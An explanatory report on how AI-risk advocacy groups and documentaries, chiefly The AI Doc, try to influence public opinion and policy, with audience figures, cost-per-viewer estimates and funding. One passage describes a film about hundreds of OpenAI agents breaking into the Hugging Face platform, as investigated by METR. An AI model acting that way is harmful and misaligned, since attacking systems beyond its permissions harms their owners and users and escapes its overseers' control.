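# How advocacy nonprofits and documentary films shape public and policy views of AI risk

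## What the campaigns and films claim, and what would count as influence

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* opened in American cinemas on 27 March 2026. In it, the director Daniel Roher, about to become a father, asks researchers, critics and company heads what artificial intelligence (AI) will do to the world his child inherits. The film's official page, Universal Pictures' *The AI Doc*, links to a "get involved" website with resources and ways to join a community. In *“The AI Doc” Opens Friday*, the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit whose co-founders appear in the film, told readers that "clarity is just the first step" and asked them to watch the film, discuss it using a guide, and sign up to what it calls the Human Movement.

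Since 2017, a growing number of films and campaigns have tried to persuade the public and lawmakers that AI carries serious risks. The term "AI risk" means any serious harm that AI may cause, and it covers two different worries. Existential risk is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or permanently and severely disempowers humanity. Present harms are those AI already causes, such as biased decisions, deepfakes (faked images or recordings of real people), lost jobs and damage to children.

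Different organisations campaign on each, and sometimes against each other. On 30 May 2023 several hundred AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction. Amnesty International, in *Global companies must act now to ensure responsible artificial intelligence* (2023), replied that the signatories included people building the technology, and that their companies already had the power to keep it from doing harm. Humans in Control, a grassroots group that Vael Gates founded in January 2026, wants above all a verifiable international agreement not to build AI that people cannot control. Many groups campaign on both. The Center for Humane Technology's campaign page for the film *The AI Doc* lists seven principles, including a duty of care towards the public, an end to products that mimic humans, and international limits agreed by governments. The allies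 listed there include both the children's group Fairplay and the Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction statement.

Anyone who claims success for a campaign or film has to specify which AI risk they mean. A law on chatbots for children would be a victory for a campaign on present harms, but a group that wants a treaty against uncontrollable AI could fairly say it had gained nothing.

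### Some terms

An advocacy nonprofit works mainly to change opinion or policy. A documentary is a non-fiction film that usually makes a case about its subject. *The Day After*, the 1983 television drama about nuclear war that AI campaigners like to cite, is therefore not a documentary.

An impact campaign is organised work around a film (screenings, discussion guides, calls to action) that aims to turn viewers into participants. The people who run these campaigns are called impact producers. In *Impact production in higher education*, Loader and Maasdorp (2024) quote Sahar Driver and Sonya Childress's remark that "today it is almost expected" that a documentary on a social issue will come with such a campaign. Nash and Corner (2016), in *Strategic impact documentary*, describe the film as a central part of a larger communication plan. Their example is *The Invisible War*, a film about sexual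 assault in the American military. Its makers were already cultivating Republican decision makers during production.

A film's influence is hard to separate from that of the events and materials around it. Someone who attends a screening, stays for the panel, takes home a guide and later writes to a senator has met four or five influences, including the film. Dartmouth's *AI's Future Depends on Today's Choices* (2026) reports that after a screening of *The AI Doc* on 28 May 2026, the panel steered the conversation away from hype and towards who builds AI and who benefits from it. A survey of people leaving that event would have measured the combined effect of the film and the panel.

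Salience is how important people consider an issue relative to other issues, which is distinct from their opinion about it. For example, someone can believe that AI may end civilisation but still choose whom to vote for based on petrol prices.

### What the campaigners claim

In an Associated Press feature that WTOP carried in March 2026, Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, hoped that *The AI Doc* would be something like *An Inconvenient Truth* or *The Social Dilemma* for AI, and would start "a movement that's the size of humanity". He thought that if 99% of people understood the basics, they would say "That doesn't sound good". The nonprofit's general theory, set out in its *What We Do*, is that public messaging helps people understand the incentives that drive technology companies, and that policy work, lawsuits and awareness campaigns then change those incentives.

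Harris and his co-founder Aza Raskin have also called for "a Day After for AI". On the Center for Humane Technology's podcast, they discussed how The Day After had helped President Reagan understand the human stakes of his decisions. Whether or not this account is accurate, it describes a different kind of influence from building a movement, because the film had to reach only the president rather than millions of viewers.

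### The chain of influence

The path from a film to a law has five steps: reach, belief, salience, public action and policy. Evidence that a film achieved one step does not show that it achieved the next. Funders have long used similar frameworks. *Assessing Creative Media's Social Impact* (Barrett and Leddy, 2009) was written for the Fledgling Fund, an American foundation that pays for films and their campaigns. Its framework starts with a good film and moves through awareness, public engagement and a stronger movement to social change. It has no separate step for salience, which matters a good deal in the case of AI.

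Reach is the number of people who got the message, which can be measured by ticket sales, audited viewing figures and audience surveys. When *The AI Doc* came to Netflix on 15 September 2026, the Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) announced that hundreds of millions of people could now see the film conveniently, which is a claim about access rather than reach. A reader in Australia replied the same day that neither the Amazon nor the YouTube version worked there. A film's message can also reach people who never see the film. Barrett and Leddy point out that far more people heard or read about *An Inconvenient Truth* than saw it. Features such as Time's *I Have This Baby on the Way. Are We Doomed?* (2026), which appeared on the day *The AI Doc* opened, presumably spread the message about AI in the same way.

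A message has changed belief when people think something they would not have thought without it. It is hard to know what they would have thought otherwise, so the cleanest evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers randomly assign people to watch the film or something else, ask both groups the same questions, and ideally ask again some weeks later.

Pollsters can measure salience by asking people to name or rank the most important problems facing the country, and repeating the question over time. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) drew on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. In various polls, around 60% of the public say they worry about losing control of AI, but respondents to this survey ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Trippenbach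 and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to mobilise the public on AI, so a low ranking also supports the case for their own work. Humans in Control has set itself a salience goal of making AI safeguards a meaningful issue in the 2028 American election.

Public action means signing, phoning, marching, donating, or voting on the issue. Good evidence of it is a record kept by someone other than the campaigner, such as a legislator's log of calls, together with a comparison to earlier months or to places the campaign never reached. What people say they would do is weaker evidence. Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative, which ranks the messages but doesn't measure how many people acted. Evidence of what people know is weaker still, because people can know about a danger and not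 act on it. The Stanford Social Innovation Review calls the widespread contrary assumption the "Information Deficit Model", in which people resist good advice only because they lack information, and anyone who knew the danger would wear a seat belt. Harris's 99% might well say that AI doesn't sound good and still do nothing about it.

Policy covers laws, regulations, court rulings and the decisions of public bodies. The usual method here is process tracing, which tests a causal claim about one case by checking for the documents and events that should exist if it were true. Researchers can check, for example, whether the film or campaign came before the draft, and whether the sponsors mention it when they have no reason to flatter anyone. *Legacy*, a film about a family's escape from welfare, addiction and violence, left unusually good evidence, according to Barrett and Leddy. An American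 spending bill that became law on 30 November 2005 included $4 million for housing projects that bear the film's name, and the bill's congressional sponsors cited the film as an inspiration. An advocacy group, Generations United, also had a large part in the outcome.

Some campaigns don't try to complete every step of the chain in order, so it is best read as a checklist of separate claims. Barrett and Leddy also describe how Seattle's parks department cancelled an order for 34,000 feet of PVC pipe after two pressure groups arranged a closed-door showing of *Blue Vinyl*, a film about the plastic's toxicity, for the city council. That screening reached only one roomful of people.

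A film can change many viewers' minds without measurably changing national opinion. Suppose one million American adults watch a documentary about existential risk, and a good experiment shows that viewing raises the share who think AI could cause human extinction from 40% to 50%. The claims about reach and belief would both be true, since the film would have changed 100,000 minds. But the United States has more than 260 million adults, so the national figure would rise by less than 0.04 of a percentage point, which is too small for any poll to detect. Whether national polls rose or stayed flat, they couldn't show whether the film had changed its viewers' minds.

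Suppose the 100,000 still rank AI below rent and health care, so the film fails on salience. Perhaps 2,000 of them write to Congress anyway, an average of fewer than five letters for each of the 435 House districts. The next year, Congress passes an AI law. If committee staff had finished the text before the premiere, the film cannot have shaped the draft, though it might have won a vote or two. The filmmakers could still truthfully say that a million people saw their film and that a law followed.

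### Three obstacles to a causal claim

People who buy a ticket to a film about the dangers of AI probably worry about AI already. If 70% of viewers and 50% of everyone else want strict rules, the whole gap may have existed before the screening. In *Could AI Make This Documentary?*, Bui, a self-described AI sceptic, thought fellow sceptics would leave *The AI Doc* and a rival film with much the same views as before. Surveying viewers before and after the screening helps, but people who attend may also be unusually ready to change their minds. Harris advises viewers to bring friends, a church group or colleagues, which would make the audience less self-selected but wouldn't remove the problem.

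Other events around the release of *The AI Doc* could also have affected public opinion. The film shared the Sundance festival of January 2026 with Valerie Veatch's *Ghost in the Machine*, a critical history of AI with its own screenings, book club and reading list. On 4 March a coalition of faith groups, labour unions, conservative media voices and others issued a declaration of principles. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) announced it for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy nonprofit. In the week of the cinema release, the Center for Humane Technology was celebrating verdicts in California and New Mexico against Meta and Google over addictive products. *'AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About' Review* (Weitzman, 2026) covers a third film, shown at the Tribeca festival in June. By October, as Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026) noted, a string of AI-driven hacks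 and other incidents had alarmed people who study the subject. If public worry rose between March and October, the film is one of many possible explanations, and not obviously the strongest. Trippenbach and colleagues found that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the open letters and summits of 2023 and picked up only in late August 2025, with news stories about suicides linked to chatbots.

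Other events that happen around a film's release can hide its effect or be mistaken for it. An opinion piece in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *Can documentaries change the world for the better*, credits *An Inconvenient Truth* with raising awareness of global warming, but reports that some analysts doubt how much it changed, because belief in global warming had moved so little. Belief might have fallen without the film, and the trend alone can't show whether it would have. Activists who were at work before filming began also deserve some of any credit, so The Fledgling Fund (2014) asks evaluators to separate attribution (the film caused the change) from contribution (the film helped people who were already working for it). For most films about AI, only contribution has much chance of being proven.

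Campaigners also report on their own success. The Center for Humane Technology says that its podcast has passed 27.5 million downloads and has "catalyzed international policy initiatives", but it doesn't name any alongside the claim. Such claims need not be dishonest. Staff see their successes but seldom learn which would have happened without them, and organizations rarely publish case studies of failed campaigns. Funders have the same stake in success. Barrett and Leddy say that their foundation would not be in the business if it doubted that films have social impact, though they also call a causal link between a film and broad social change "incredibly difficult" to make.

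Asking viewers does not solve this. Borum Chattoo and Das (2014) describe how Participant Media, which specialises in films on social issues, measured the response to *Girl Rising*, a documentary about gender equality. Nearly nine in ten viewers came away understanding more, and nearly half said they had done something in their community as a direct result. Viewers reported both the action and its cause, and no outsider checked either. Nash and Corner judge that, across the field, people have widely claimed a direct connection between documentaries and specific social change but have seldom demonstrated it.

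### Chronology, 2017 to 2026

- January 2017: Asilomar AI Principles
- November 2017: *Slaughterbots*
- April 2018: *Do You Trust This Computer?*
- January 2020: *Coded Bias* and *The Social Dilemma*, Sundance
- September 2020: *The Social Dilemma*, Netflix
- November 2022: ChatGPT
- March 2023: Future of Life Institute's pause letter
- 30 May 2023: Center for AI Safety's extinction statement
- November 2023: Bletchley Park summit
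- August 2024: European Union's AI Act in force
- September 2024: veto of California's SB 1047
- September 2025: California's SB 53
- October 2025: Statement on Superintelligence
- January 2026: Humans in Control; *The AI Doc* and *Ghost in the Machine*, Sundance
- 4 March 2026: Pro-Human AI Declaration
- 27 March 2026: *The AI Doc*, American cinemas
- June 2026: *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About*, Tribeca
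- 15 September 2026: *The AI Doc*, Netflix

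## Documentary films: how they were made, distributed and seen

*The AI Doc* began as talk on the awards circuit in early 2023 between the teams behind Roher's *Navalny* and *Everything Everywhere All at Once*. They thought they might finish something within a year, according to an Associated Press feature carried by WTOP, but it took almost three. Roher did not initiate the project. He told the audience at the Sundance premiere that the producers had asked him to direct and that he had at first refused outright, according to Silverstein's report for the festival, *“The AI Doc” Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer* (2026).

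### How the makers of *The AI Doc* got their interviews

Three weeks after both teams won Oscars in March 2023, the producer Ted Tremper, who had worked on *The Daily Show*, sent more than 80 emails asking leaders of the AI industry to talk. Six answered, and over many off-the-record conversations they helped the filmmakers eventually reach the company heads. Finding interviewees this way favours people whom the first contacts know and trust, though the filmmakers partly offset this by holding about 140 preliminary interviews, by Silverstein's count. More than 40 people then spoke on camera, and the transcripts ran to some 3,300 pages. If a page takes about a minute to speak, a 104-minute film can include roughly 3% of that material, and less after allowing for animation and scenes of Roher's family.

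The guests included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The most notable absentees were Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, and accounts differ on why. Silverstein writes that both declined, while the critic for Screen Anarchy, a film website, writes that Musk agreed but never showed up and that Zuckerberg never returned the call. The critic thinks Roher's Oscar gave him the credibility to get so many other guests. Another director, Adam Bhala Lough, tried repeatedly to interview Altman, failed, and made *Deepfaking Sam Altman* (2025) about a chatbot he built as a substitute.

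Such access carries a risk, since chief executives care how they come across and can withdraw. The producers evidently considered this, because Tremper and his colleague Diane Becker later taught a class on how to secure such interviews and keep editorial independence from the people who grant them. The Sundance Institute advertises it as *Producers Diane Becker and Ted Tremper on Making THE AI DOC*.

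Playgrounds, Cottage M and Fishbowl Films produced the film. Focus Features, which belongs to Universal, acquired the worldwide rights in October 2024, fifteen months before the premiere. The box-office database The Numbers lists no budget, and the main credits name companies rather than investors, so it is unclear where the money came from during the eighteen months between Tremper's emails and the studio deal.

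The filmmakers wanted to do more than sell tickets. Jonathan Wang, one of the five producers, told Focus Features that his job was to manage "all these disparate voices" so that the film stayed balanced and could "affect social change". When Focus Features announced the release, it promised "an inspiring call to attention" and "a stark wake-up call". A film can therefore work as advocacy even if no advocacy nonprofit commissioned it.

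### The part of the Center for Humane Technology

Three co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology appear in the film: Tristan Harris, Aza Raskin and Randima Fernando. None is among its five producers, and the Center is not one of the production companies. The Associated Press reports that Harris has no financial stake in the film's success. He and his colleagues may have given the filmmakers uncredited advice, but there is no good reason to call the Center a producer.

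The Center for Humane Technology's larger role was to run an impact campaign for the film. It asks viewers "what now?" and offers them the discussion guide, the Human Movement and a report called the AI Roadmap, which proposes specific laws, product standards and cultural norms based on the campaign's seven principles. The Center also invites donations and names seventeen allied organisations, including the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (a hawkish Washington think tank), the MIT Media Lab and a Buddhist group.

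When the film reached Netflix, the Center for Humane Technology asked supporters to share it with five people and host a screening to help create "massive public pressure". Harris and the film's director were still promoting it together on 8 October 2026, when they appeared on Democracy Now! more than six months after the cinema release. The Center's motivated supporters help spread Roher's film, and the Center can campaign around a studio-backed feature that, as far as the credits show, it did not pay for.

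The Center's campaign page doesn't give the number of guides downloaded, members enrolled or screenings held. Some institutions have held events, such as the Dartmouth screening in May. In a comment under the Netflix announcement, Sister Rose Pacatte recalled hearing Harris and others speak about AI and the film that same month at a Vatican-sponsored event in Rome. A reader's comment is weak evidence, and she didn't say whether anyone showed the film. Neither the campaign page nor the announcement mentions a screening for lawmakers, which would be the nearest equivalent to the closed showing of *Blue Vinyl* for Seattle's city council.

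### From Sundance to Netflix

*The AI Doc* premiered at Sundance on 27 January 2026. Two months later Focus Features opened it in 786 American cinemas, a wide release for a documentary. It took $646,020 over the first weekend, or $822 per cinema, according to The Numbers. At an average ticket price of $10 to $15, that is only 55 to 82 tickets per cinema in three days. Takings fell by 61% the following weekend and had reached $1,271,825 in total by 9 April, when the daily figures stop.

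At the same prices, that total means 85,000 to 127,000 tickets, or about one for every 2,000 to 3,000 American adults. It slightly understates the run, because one Laemmle cinema in Los Angeles kept showing the film until 19 April. The Numbers also lists no foreign takings, although the film had small releases in New Zealand, Uruguay and Australia. Even so, the cinema audience was only about a tenth of the million viewers in the earlier hypothetical example, and even a million would be too few to move a national poll.

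*Melania*, a political documentary about the First Lady that opened the same winter, took about $7 million in its first weekend, the best start in 14 years for a documentary other than a concert film, according to Fortune (2026). *The AI Doc* took less than a tenth as much. The comparison is harsh, because few documentaries could match a film about a sitting First Lady, but *Melania*'s opening does show that documentaries can still draw an audience to cinemas.

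After the cinema release, Universal put the film on sale for home viewing on 14 April. It reached the streaming service Peacock, which shares a parent company with Universal, on 15 May and Netflix on 15 September, according to *Un documentar nou pe Netflix arată „care-i faza” cu AI-ul* (2026), from the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3. Most people who have seen the film probably saw it at home. There are no public figures for sales, rentals or Peacock viewing, so the cinema audience is the best measured, though it may be the smallest part of the total.

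### "Available to", "views" and "viewers"

Once a film is on a streaming service, campaigners and journalists often cite three kinds of number as though they meant the same thing.

The Center for Humane Technology's "hundreds of millions" is the number of people the film was "available to", meaning those who could have watched it. That is a reasonable estimate of potential viewers, since Netflix has well over 300 million subscribers and each subscription can serve a household. But it should be somewhat lower, because visitors from some countries see a notice on Netflix's page for the film that they can't watch it there.

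Netflix calculates a title's "views" by dividing the total hours people spent watching it by its running time, then rounding to the nearest 100,000 (ScreenCrush, 2026). For *The AI Doc*, which runs 104 minutes, Netflix would report one million views if four million accounts each watched the first 26 minutes. It would report the same number if one million accounts watched the whole film, but only this second audience would have heard the conclusion.

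"Viewers," meaning individual people, are the hardest to count. A family of four watching together is four viewers but produces one view, while one person who watches twice produces two. To estimate the number of viewers from the number of accounts, someone has to survey households or assume an average number of people per screen.

Netflix publishes weekly figures only for its most popular titles. Moore (2025), in *Wayward, House of Guinness and Alice in Borderland Make Debuts*, describes a list of 40 titles worldwide, so a documentary can draw a respectable audience without appearing on it. Most of the titles competing for those places are not about technology. The true-crime film *Maternal Instinct*, which Netflix added on 12 June, had 50.4 million views in What's on Netflix's *Most Watched Documentaries on Netflix in 2026 So Far* (2026), though it had been available for only a couple of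 weeks of the period counted. Since 2023 Netflix has also published half-yearly reports that cover nearly everything it streams. If it continues, a figure for *The AI Doc* should appear in 2027, but ScreenCrush points out that outsiders cannot verify Netflix's numbers.

Audience figures differ widely for *The Social Dilemma*, the 2020 film about social media that Harris wants *The AI Doc* to emulate. Netflix told its shareholders that 38 million households had watched it in its first four weeks. The Center for Humane Technology's *Awareness in Action* puts the audience at more than 100 million viewers in 190 countries as of 2025.

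The 38 million figure comes from Netflix's own records. At the time, Netflix counted a household after two minutes of viewing, so the figure includes an unknown number of people who stopped watching soon after they started. The four million accounts in the example above would have counted as four million households under that rule, but count as one million views under the present one. The 38 million also excludes anyone who first watched the film after its first month, and it counts households rather than people.

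The figure of 100 million comes from the Center for Humane Technology. Its separate page for *The Social Dilemma* labels the number "estimated viewers", and neither page explains the estimate. The figure could well be right. If two people watched in each of the 38 million households, the film had 76 million viewers within a month, and four more years of streaming and classroom use might supply the rest. If half of those households switched off early, the total would be much lower. The 190 countries match the number in which Netflix says it operates, which suggests that this part of the claim describes availability. The page also still has "TK", an editor's mark for text to be supplied later, where the name of a parents' or activists' group should be, which is a reason for caution about its claims. The figure of 38 million households is better documented, but both figures show that the film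 reached a far larger audience than *The AI Doc* had in cinemas.

### Other films and the campaigners' role in them

Advocacy groups' involvement in films has ranged from full control to none. The table sorts eight films by the groups' role and includes *The Thinking Game*, for which an AI laboratory gave the filmmakers access.

| Film | Campaigners' role | Main routes to an audience |
|---|---|---|
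| *Slaughterbots* (2017) | Producer: Future of Life Institute | YouTube |
| *The Social Dilemma* (2020) | Partner: Center for Humane Technology | Sundance, Netflix |
| *Coded Bias* (2020) | Central subject: Joy Buolamwini | Sundance, public television, Netflix |
| *The AI Doc* (2026) | Interviewees, then campaign partner: Center for Humane Technology | Sundance, cinemas, Peacock, Netflix |
| *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About* (2026) | Interviewee: Geoffrey Hinton | Tribeca |
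| *AI Gone Wild* (2026) | Interviewees from two research nonprofits | Netflix |
| *Ghost in the Machine* (2026) | None in the main credits | Sundance |
| *The Thinking Game* (2024) | None; Google DeepMind cooperated | Tribeca, YouTube |

*Slaughterbots* is a short drama in which swarms of tiny drones pick out and kill people. The Future of Life Institute made it with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who speaks to the camera at the end, and campaigners showed it at a United Nations meeting on weapons. This section includes it, although it isn't a documentary, because it is the clearest case of a nonprofit producing a film itself, with nobody outside the campaign exercising editorial judgement over the message.

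Jeff Orlowski directed *The Social Dilemma* and worked with the Center for Humane Technology from an early stage. The Center dates the collaboration to 2018, two years before Sundance, and says that the film presents its "core analysis" of how companies compete for attention and that they shared the goal of exposing manipulative design. The Center has a reason to make its role sound large, especially since it also credits the film with helping to bring about lawsuits. Even so, the partnership went well beyond anything documented for *The AI Doc*, where the Center's visible work was limited to the interviews and the period after the film was finished.

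Shalini Kantayya's *Coded Bias* is about the present harms of AI. It follows Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, after she finds that facial recognition software fails to detect darker-skinned faces. Buolamwini also founded the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy nonprofit. Although Kantayya directed and produced the film, Buolamwini's campaign supplies the plot, so her cause gets more screen time than it would if she were only an interviewee. Netflix added the film in April 2021, a few months before its published weekly lists begin, so they contain no figure for the film's launch.

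The 2026 films rely less on campaigners. Valerie Veatch wrote, directed and produced *Ghost in the Machine*, which is distributed by ITVS, a nonprofit that brings independent documentaries to American public television. ITVS does not work to change AI policy, so it is not an advocacy group in the sense used here. Veatch still makes a strong argument in the film, tracing Silicon Valley's ideas about intelligence back to eugenics. She discussed it alongside the makers of *The AI Doc* at the Sundance Institute's session *Beyond the Hype*.

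*AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About* comes from the British production company 72 Films, and its executive producers include Barbara Broccoli, long the producer of the James Bond films. The British Council, which catalogues British films for festivals, gives the film's length as 128 minutes and lists no advocacy group in the credits. The director, Nick Holt, begins with Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI. Weitzman quotes Hinton as saying in the film that "my main mission now is to warn people". Any filmmaker looking for the founders of the field would have called Hinton, so campaigners did not need to get him or his warning into the film.

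*AI Gone Wild* has less in common with the other films. It describes how hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own) broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Netflix released it on 12 October 2026, three months after the attack, as part of a series of quickly made documentaries. Becker said that *The AI Doc* was out of date "literally the minute we started making it", and a quick production avoids much of that problem. *New Instadoc Depicts AI Agents’ Unprecedented Hugging Face Cyberattack* (Pozirekides, 2026) lists among the interviewees a researcher from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI's development. METR had also investigated the attack, and the filmmakers drew on its report for the agents' behaviour and conversations, which they voiced with AI. A nonprofit can therefore shape a film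 by publishing the best account of an event, without running a campaign.

AI laboratories can also help make and distribute documentaries. For *The Thinking Game*, the director Greg Kohs spent years filming inside Google DeepMind, following Hassabis and his colleagues as they worked on AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. The company later put the film on its own YouTube channel for free. Like the Center with *The Social Dilemma*, DeepMind had a view of AI, supplied the people and the story, and helped to spread the film. A laboratory has the further advantage of deciding whether anyone can film inside it. Hassabis also appears in *The AI Doc*, as one of more than 40 speakers.

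### What a minute of attention costs

Not all campaigners wait for a film studio. Since the mid-2010s, donors worried about existential risk have paid for YouTube channels, podcasts and short clips that explain it. These are much cheaper than a feature film, and YouTube counts every view. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on “GiveWell for AI Safety”*, tried to work out which of them give donors the most for their money. (GiveWell is a charity evaluator that compares health charities by what they achieve per dollar.)

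Some budgets are substantial. Rational Animations, which makes animated explainers, said it had spent $4,395,132 in grants. The grants found on record came to about $3.2 million, which leaves out more than a quarter of that spending. The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours spent about $126,000 on one video for its channel AI in Context, more than half of it on staff time. Drew Spartz, who runs AI Species, valued everything he had put into his channel at $200,000, half of which was his own unpaid labour.

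Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

The first three terms give the minutes people spent watching. Where a creator supplied no data, the estimate assumes that the average viewer watches 33% of a video. The other three terms are weights that the person doing the calculation has to choose.

- **Qa, the audience.** A random human being counts as 1. Normal values run from 0.1 to 100, although the authors would go as high as a billion for an audience consisting only of the American president.
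- **Qf, the fidelity of the message.** This measures how well a video gets an important idea across, compared with an average video by Robert Miles, a British YouTuber who has explained AI safety for about ten years. If you would trade two minutes of some other video for one of his, that video scores 0.5.
- **Qm, the alignment of the message.** It runs from −1 to 1 and measures how far the message matches what the donor wants people to hear. A donor who most wants viewers to change career might give a video calling for a pause in AI development 0.5. A video urging the fastest possible development would get −1.

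Abramovitch and Chen estimate, for example, that people have watched Miles's own channel for 31.6 million minutes. They knew of about $300,000 in grants to him over three years and extended that rate over ten years to get a cost of $1 million, or 31.6 minutes per dollar before any weighting. They gave his audience a weight of 12, and his fidelity score is 1 by definition. If his message also scores 1, the result is 31.6 × 12, or about 380 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar.

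They estimate that a dollar of YouTube advertising buys about 8 minutes of attention. A 2025 Super Bowl advertisement buys about the same (120 million people watching for half a minute, at a price of $8 million), and paying people the average global wage to watch would buy 10 minutes per dollar. Miles therefore gets about four times as many minutes per dollar as advertising, not counting the cost of making an advertisement. The rest of his advantage comes from the audience weight of 12.

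That weight came from informally asking around 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched. Everyone named Miles first, and three said they worked in the field because of him. Rational Animations got a 4, and with the same weight Miles's result would drop from 380 to about 126. Another creator in the ranking objected that people think of Miles first because he was the earliest and, unlike many others, shows his face. That seems a fair point, but his influence on three careers also has value, which a simple count of minutes would miss.

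The same creator disputed the basic data. He said that the ranking understated the minutes for his short clips tenfold and overstated his costs threefold, and that correcting both would raise his score from 18 to 389. Abramovitch welcomed corrections to the viewing data but defended the cost figure, because he had counted unpaid work for every channel. The creator also doubted that people watch 33% of a podcast, since viewers of his own most popular podcasts watched only 12%. On the Future of Life Institute's channel, he found that the podcast accounted for perhaps 1 million of the 17 million views. About 12 million came from its three most-watched videos, on *Slaughterbots* and nuclear war. That combined total is the closest figure available here for the audience of *Slaughterbots* alone.

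The unweighted part of the formula also works for cinemas. If everyone who bought a ticket to *The AI Doc* stayed for all 104 minutes, its two-week American run produced between 9 and 13 million viewer-minutes. Miles's channel has produced about three times as many over ten years, mostly from videos of him talking to a camera. Ticket revenue also offsets the cost of reaching viewers, as sponsorship does for the podcast *Cognitive Revolution*. Abramovitch and Chen subtract the podcast's $500,000 of revenue from its $750,000 of costs, which makes each remaining dollar look three times as productive.

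Numbers like these already help to raise money. Mox, which plans to pay twenty people to spend three months making videos about AI safety, tells prospective fellows that each dollar yields about 120 viewer-minutes and calls this "an opportunity for attention arbitrage". Its figure is nearly four times the unweighted one for Miles. Viewer-minutes measure only reach, the first step in the chain of influence. None of the terms in the formula measures whether viewers came away believing anything new, and a donor who sets Qf by personal taste is assuming an effect on their beliefs.

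## Advocacy organisations: methods, money and legal limits

Most organisations that campaign on AI risk collect signatures, brief legislators, march, draft bills or pay for opinion polls rather than make films. American tax law limits how much a charity can spend on influencing legislation. That limit does not apply to companies and investors who want lighter rules, or to Anthropic, the AI company that has paid for much of the election campaigning for stricter rules.

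### Open letters

The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014 by the physicist Max Tegmark and colleagues, published its pause letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter called for all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, and Elon Musk. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, though the early list was unreliable. It included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who said he had not signed. No major laboratory paused, and Musk announced his own AI company within four months of the letter.

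Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit in San Francisco, asked for much less. Its statement says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. It contained no specific demands, so Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis could sign it, as Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton did. By signing, the heads of the leading laboratories publicly accepted that their products might cause human extinction, but they did not promise to do anything about it. Campaigners have quoted this admission ever since.

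The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, of October 2025, again made a demand, calling for a ban on developing AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 100,000 people signed, including Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, but Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not. So far, no letter seems to have both asked something of the companies and attracted their support.

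Signing an open letter is a form of public action, but it takes only a few seconds, and the organisation that counts the signatures wants a large number. Letters are probably better evidence of what prominent people will endorse than of how many others care.

### Briefings, protests, bills and polls

ControlAI, a British advocacy nonprofit, asks legislators for private meetings, explains existential risk to them and invites them to sign a public statement. More than 100 British parliamentarians have signed. Like the closed showing of *Blue Vinyl* in Seattle, these briefings reach a very small audience of people who vote on policy.

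PauseAI began in the Netherlands in 2023 and relies mostly on volunteers. The group demonstrates outside AI laboratories and summits and calls for an international treaty to halt the training of the most powerful systems. In June 2025 it staged a mock trial of Google DeepMind outside the company's London office. Protests of this size matter mainly for the news coverage and recruits they bring in.

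Encode started in 2020 as a student campaign against the use of algorithms in California's courts. Today it is best known for sponsoring bills. In California, a "sponsor" can be an outside organisation that proposes a bill to a legislator, helps draft it and finds support. Encode was a sponsor of SB 53, which set transparency rules for large AI companies. Legislative records name a bill's sponsors, so Encode's role is easier to trace than a film's.

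The AI Policy Institute, founded by Daniel Colson in 2023, commissions polls and gives the results to journalists and legislators. A politician who is nervous about supporting a restriction can learn from a poll that voters would back it. But the Institute favours such restrictions and chooses the questions, so its results need checking against polls by people who have no position on AI.

Two of the best-known groups working on present harms use research in their advocacy. Joy Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League tests commercial systems for bias and has urged air travellers to refuse face scans at American airports, which they can do without a new law. The AI Now Institute publishes reports on the power of technology companies. Its two directors, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, advised the chair of the Federal Trade Commission on AI before leading the institute, and a regulator can act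 on such advice without waiting for Congress.

### Who pays

An American charity has to publish its yearly tax return, Form 990, but the names of its large donors generally stay confidential, as Chung (2024) explains in *Tax-Exempt Organizations under I.R.C. Section 501(c)*, a guide for Congress. Outsiders who want to identify those donors therefore depend on what the donors and organisations choose to disclose.

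In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute tokens that its tax return valued at about $665 million. The Center for AI Safety has received much of its money from Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), the main funder of work on existential risk. Many groups that appear regularly in the news are tiny. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said in October 2025 that the group had three full-time staff. The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, had one employee, its founder Tyler Johnston, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025).

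The table compares these groups with the two largest election networks, which have more complete records because committees must report what they spend on federal elections.

| Organisation | Main method | Staff or money on record | Known backers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Open letters, grants | About $665 million from one gift, 2021 | Vitalik Buterin |
| Encode | Sponsoring bills | 3 full-time staff, 2025 | Not fully disclosed, according to OpenAI |
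| The Midas Project | Monitoring companies | 1 employee, 2025 | None from Musk, according to its founder |
| Public First Action | Elections, for stricter rules | $80 million raised | Anthropic (half) |
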